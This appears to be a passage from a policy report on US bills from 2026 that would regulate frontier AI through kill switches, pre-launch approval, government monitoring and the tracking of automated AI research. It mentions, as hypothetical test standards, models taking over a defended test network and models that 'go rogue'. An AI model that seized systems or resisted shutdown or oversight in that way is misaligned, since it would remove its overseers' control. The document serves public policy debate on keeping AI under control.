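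The AI Kill Switch Act concerns what happens after a launch. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

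Developers can already switch off a hosted model for customers, as Anthropic did within hours with Fable 5 in June. A shutdown requirement would matter more for copies inside a company, where dozens of AI agents may be running on different systems. It would not work on weights that somebody has downloaded or stolen.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a broader law, with a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It can adapt to new dangers without new legislation, but courts usually decide what was reasonable after the harm has happened, so it would give a company preparing a launch less guidance than a published standard. In October, *Democrats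 prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as still a long way from a deal.

Democrats proposed many other ideas that autumn. One bill would create a safety board with 45 days of access to new models, compared with 30 days in the June order. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed her own framework.

Two further proposals would mainly give the government information about AI systems that help build their successors. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far models can carry out AI research by themselves (Office of Rep. Whitesides). A framework published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Neither proposal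 would stop a launch, but both could help a later approval regime, since officials need to know how much automated research companies already do before they can set a sensible limit on it.

### What developers and safety groups want

Anthropic is the clearest supporter of approval among the large developers, judging by Amodei's aviation-style proposal and the company's statement on Fable 5.

OpenAI's blueprint from the same summer was weaker. It called for CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that CAISI could not block a launch and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. It also warns that vague terms can make a law unenforceable. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting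 cyber incidents, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

Support for some form of control extends beyond the companies' policy departments. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Requesting such tools is easier than accepting a government's refusal to approve one's own product, so the statement doesn't show how many of them would support MONITOR or SAFE.

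Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a common rule. A developer that delays a model alone loses customers to its competitors, while a law makes all of them wait. A company could therefore sincerely want regulation and still oppose the strictest version. It might also want rules that are easy for a large company to follow and hard for a new one.

A coalition of advocacy groups objects to letting developers shape the standard at all. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government. They also wanted independent evaluation of models before internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE comes closest to these demands, while FRONTIER lacks the binding standards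 that the groups call a minimum.

### Would a law prevent political abuse?

A government that can refuse approval can use that power to reward friends and punish critics, as Londoño of the Cato Institute warns.

A good statute would make abuse easier to detect and challenge. If SAFE's standard barred models that took over a defended test network in more than 1 of 20 attempts, a company whose model met the standard could show a judge that officials had refused approval for some other reason. Anthropic had no such rule to cite in June.

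The bills would still give the power to a department whose head the president can fire at will. Under the July FRONTIER text, the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, who licenses the verifiers and can revoke their licences. This weakens the claim that private verification would keep politics out of the process. Congress could create a commission with members from both parties, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but that would only partly solve the problem, since President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025.

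Critics and supporters of licensing often compare it with different alternatives. Any of these bills would increase the risk of abuse if the government otherwise had no influence over launches. But in the summer of 2026, officials used private letters and informal requests, and a law with a public standard and court review would probably carry less risk than that. This is the relevant comparison as long as the administration keeps its informal veto. To reduce the risk, though, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export powers to block launches. Otherwise, an official who disliked a company could let it pass the safety review and then send it an "is informed" notice.

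### Delay and the cost of a missed deadline

Any rule for what happens when the agency misses its deadline has a serious drawback. OpenAI's blueprint would let the model launch, so a developer might benefit from making its evidence slow to examine. If approval is required, as under MONITOR, the model waits, and customers go without a useful product because the agency is short of staff.

Suppose a regulator can finish only half of its reviews in 30 days. The other half of new models would launch without a finished evaluation under OpenAI's rule, or be delayed under a strict approval rule, even if they were safe. More staff would help in both cases, but Congress could also make what happens after an unfinished review depend on the model's danger. A model far below every capability threshold could launch automatically on day 31, while one that had taken over a test network would have to wait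 for a decision.

This approach requires a quick first test that reliably separates dangerous models from the rest, because a weak test would clear dangerous models by default. As more frontier models reach the dangerous level, fewer would qualify for automatic approval, so the approach would save less time each year.

### Large companies, open weights and foreign models

The July FRONTIER text reserves its most expensive duties for the largest developers, to limit the advantage that regulation gives large companies. A $4 billion company might gain an advantage over a $6 billion competitor that has to hire a verifier.

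A company's size is a poor guide to danger when small companies can adapt powerful open-weight models. A better rule might depend on the model's tested abilities, with the government subsidising tests for small developers. The government would have to pay for more tests and find the models before they could be tested.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with. The July text treats releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the company has already hosted the model for months. The rule is sensible, but the developer would still decide whether to publish the weights. Under MONITOR or SAFE, officials could block the release of the weights and still allow the hosted version.

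None of the bills could reliably control a foreign company that publishes its model weights from abroad. American courts can fine a foreign developer that does business in the United States, and officials could put pressure on American websites that host the weights, but users could still download them elsewhere. Opponents conclude that requiring approval would hold back careful American companies while criminals used foreign models.

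The objection is weaker if the restricted model is well ahead of any model people can download. A six-month delay would then give hospitals and software companies time to repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. If a free foreign model is equally capable, refusing to approve Osprey would protect hardly anyone. The regulator would therefore need to know how far behind the foreign models are, which is a good reason for CAISI to keep testing them.

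### Use before release

SAFE would require tests before internal deployment, so it would cover the period of internal use before release, which approval at release would have missed with Mythos Preview. Its evaluators would already be on site, which should also help them notice when a model changes.

The drawback is that officials would be involved in ordinary research. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, and engineers try some of them for only a few hours. Testing every version before anyone used it would slow work down a great deal, but if only the finished version needed a test, staff could use a nearly finished model for weeks and call it a prototype. SAFE would need a clear definition of internal deployment, which existing laws mostly lack.

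In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also called truly independent monitors inside companies among the most promising suggestions he had heard. The July FRONTIER text is less intrusive. Verifiers assess internal use, and companies send the government regular summaries. Officials might learn about a dangerous internal model this way, but a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the company had been using the model internally for two months.

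### Where the bills stand

No chamber had voted on any of these bills by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff introduced it in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, following an outline on 19 November |
| FRONTIER Act | The July version went to House committees on 23 July; Trahan has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
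| Senate duty-of-care bill | Under negotiation in September; no agreement reported by October |

Targeted News Service published Schiff's announcement of MONITOR a month before the current Congress ends. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any of these proposals would therefore need his support or many Republican votes.

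SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, who wants "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee handling the bill, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin. A shutdown power may therefore have a better chance of passing than a requirement for approval before launch.

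Whether federal law should override state law could be as difficult to settle as approval. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills would now override stronger state laws. This should please Republicans such as Chip Roy, who called an override a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But the administration has wanted an override since 2025, and the sponsors gave up one of their best ways to win the president's signature by removing it.
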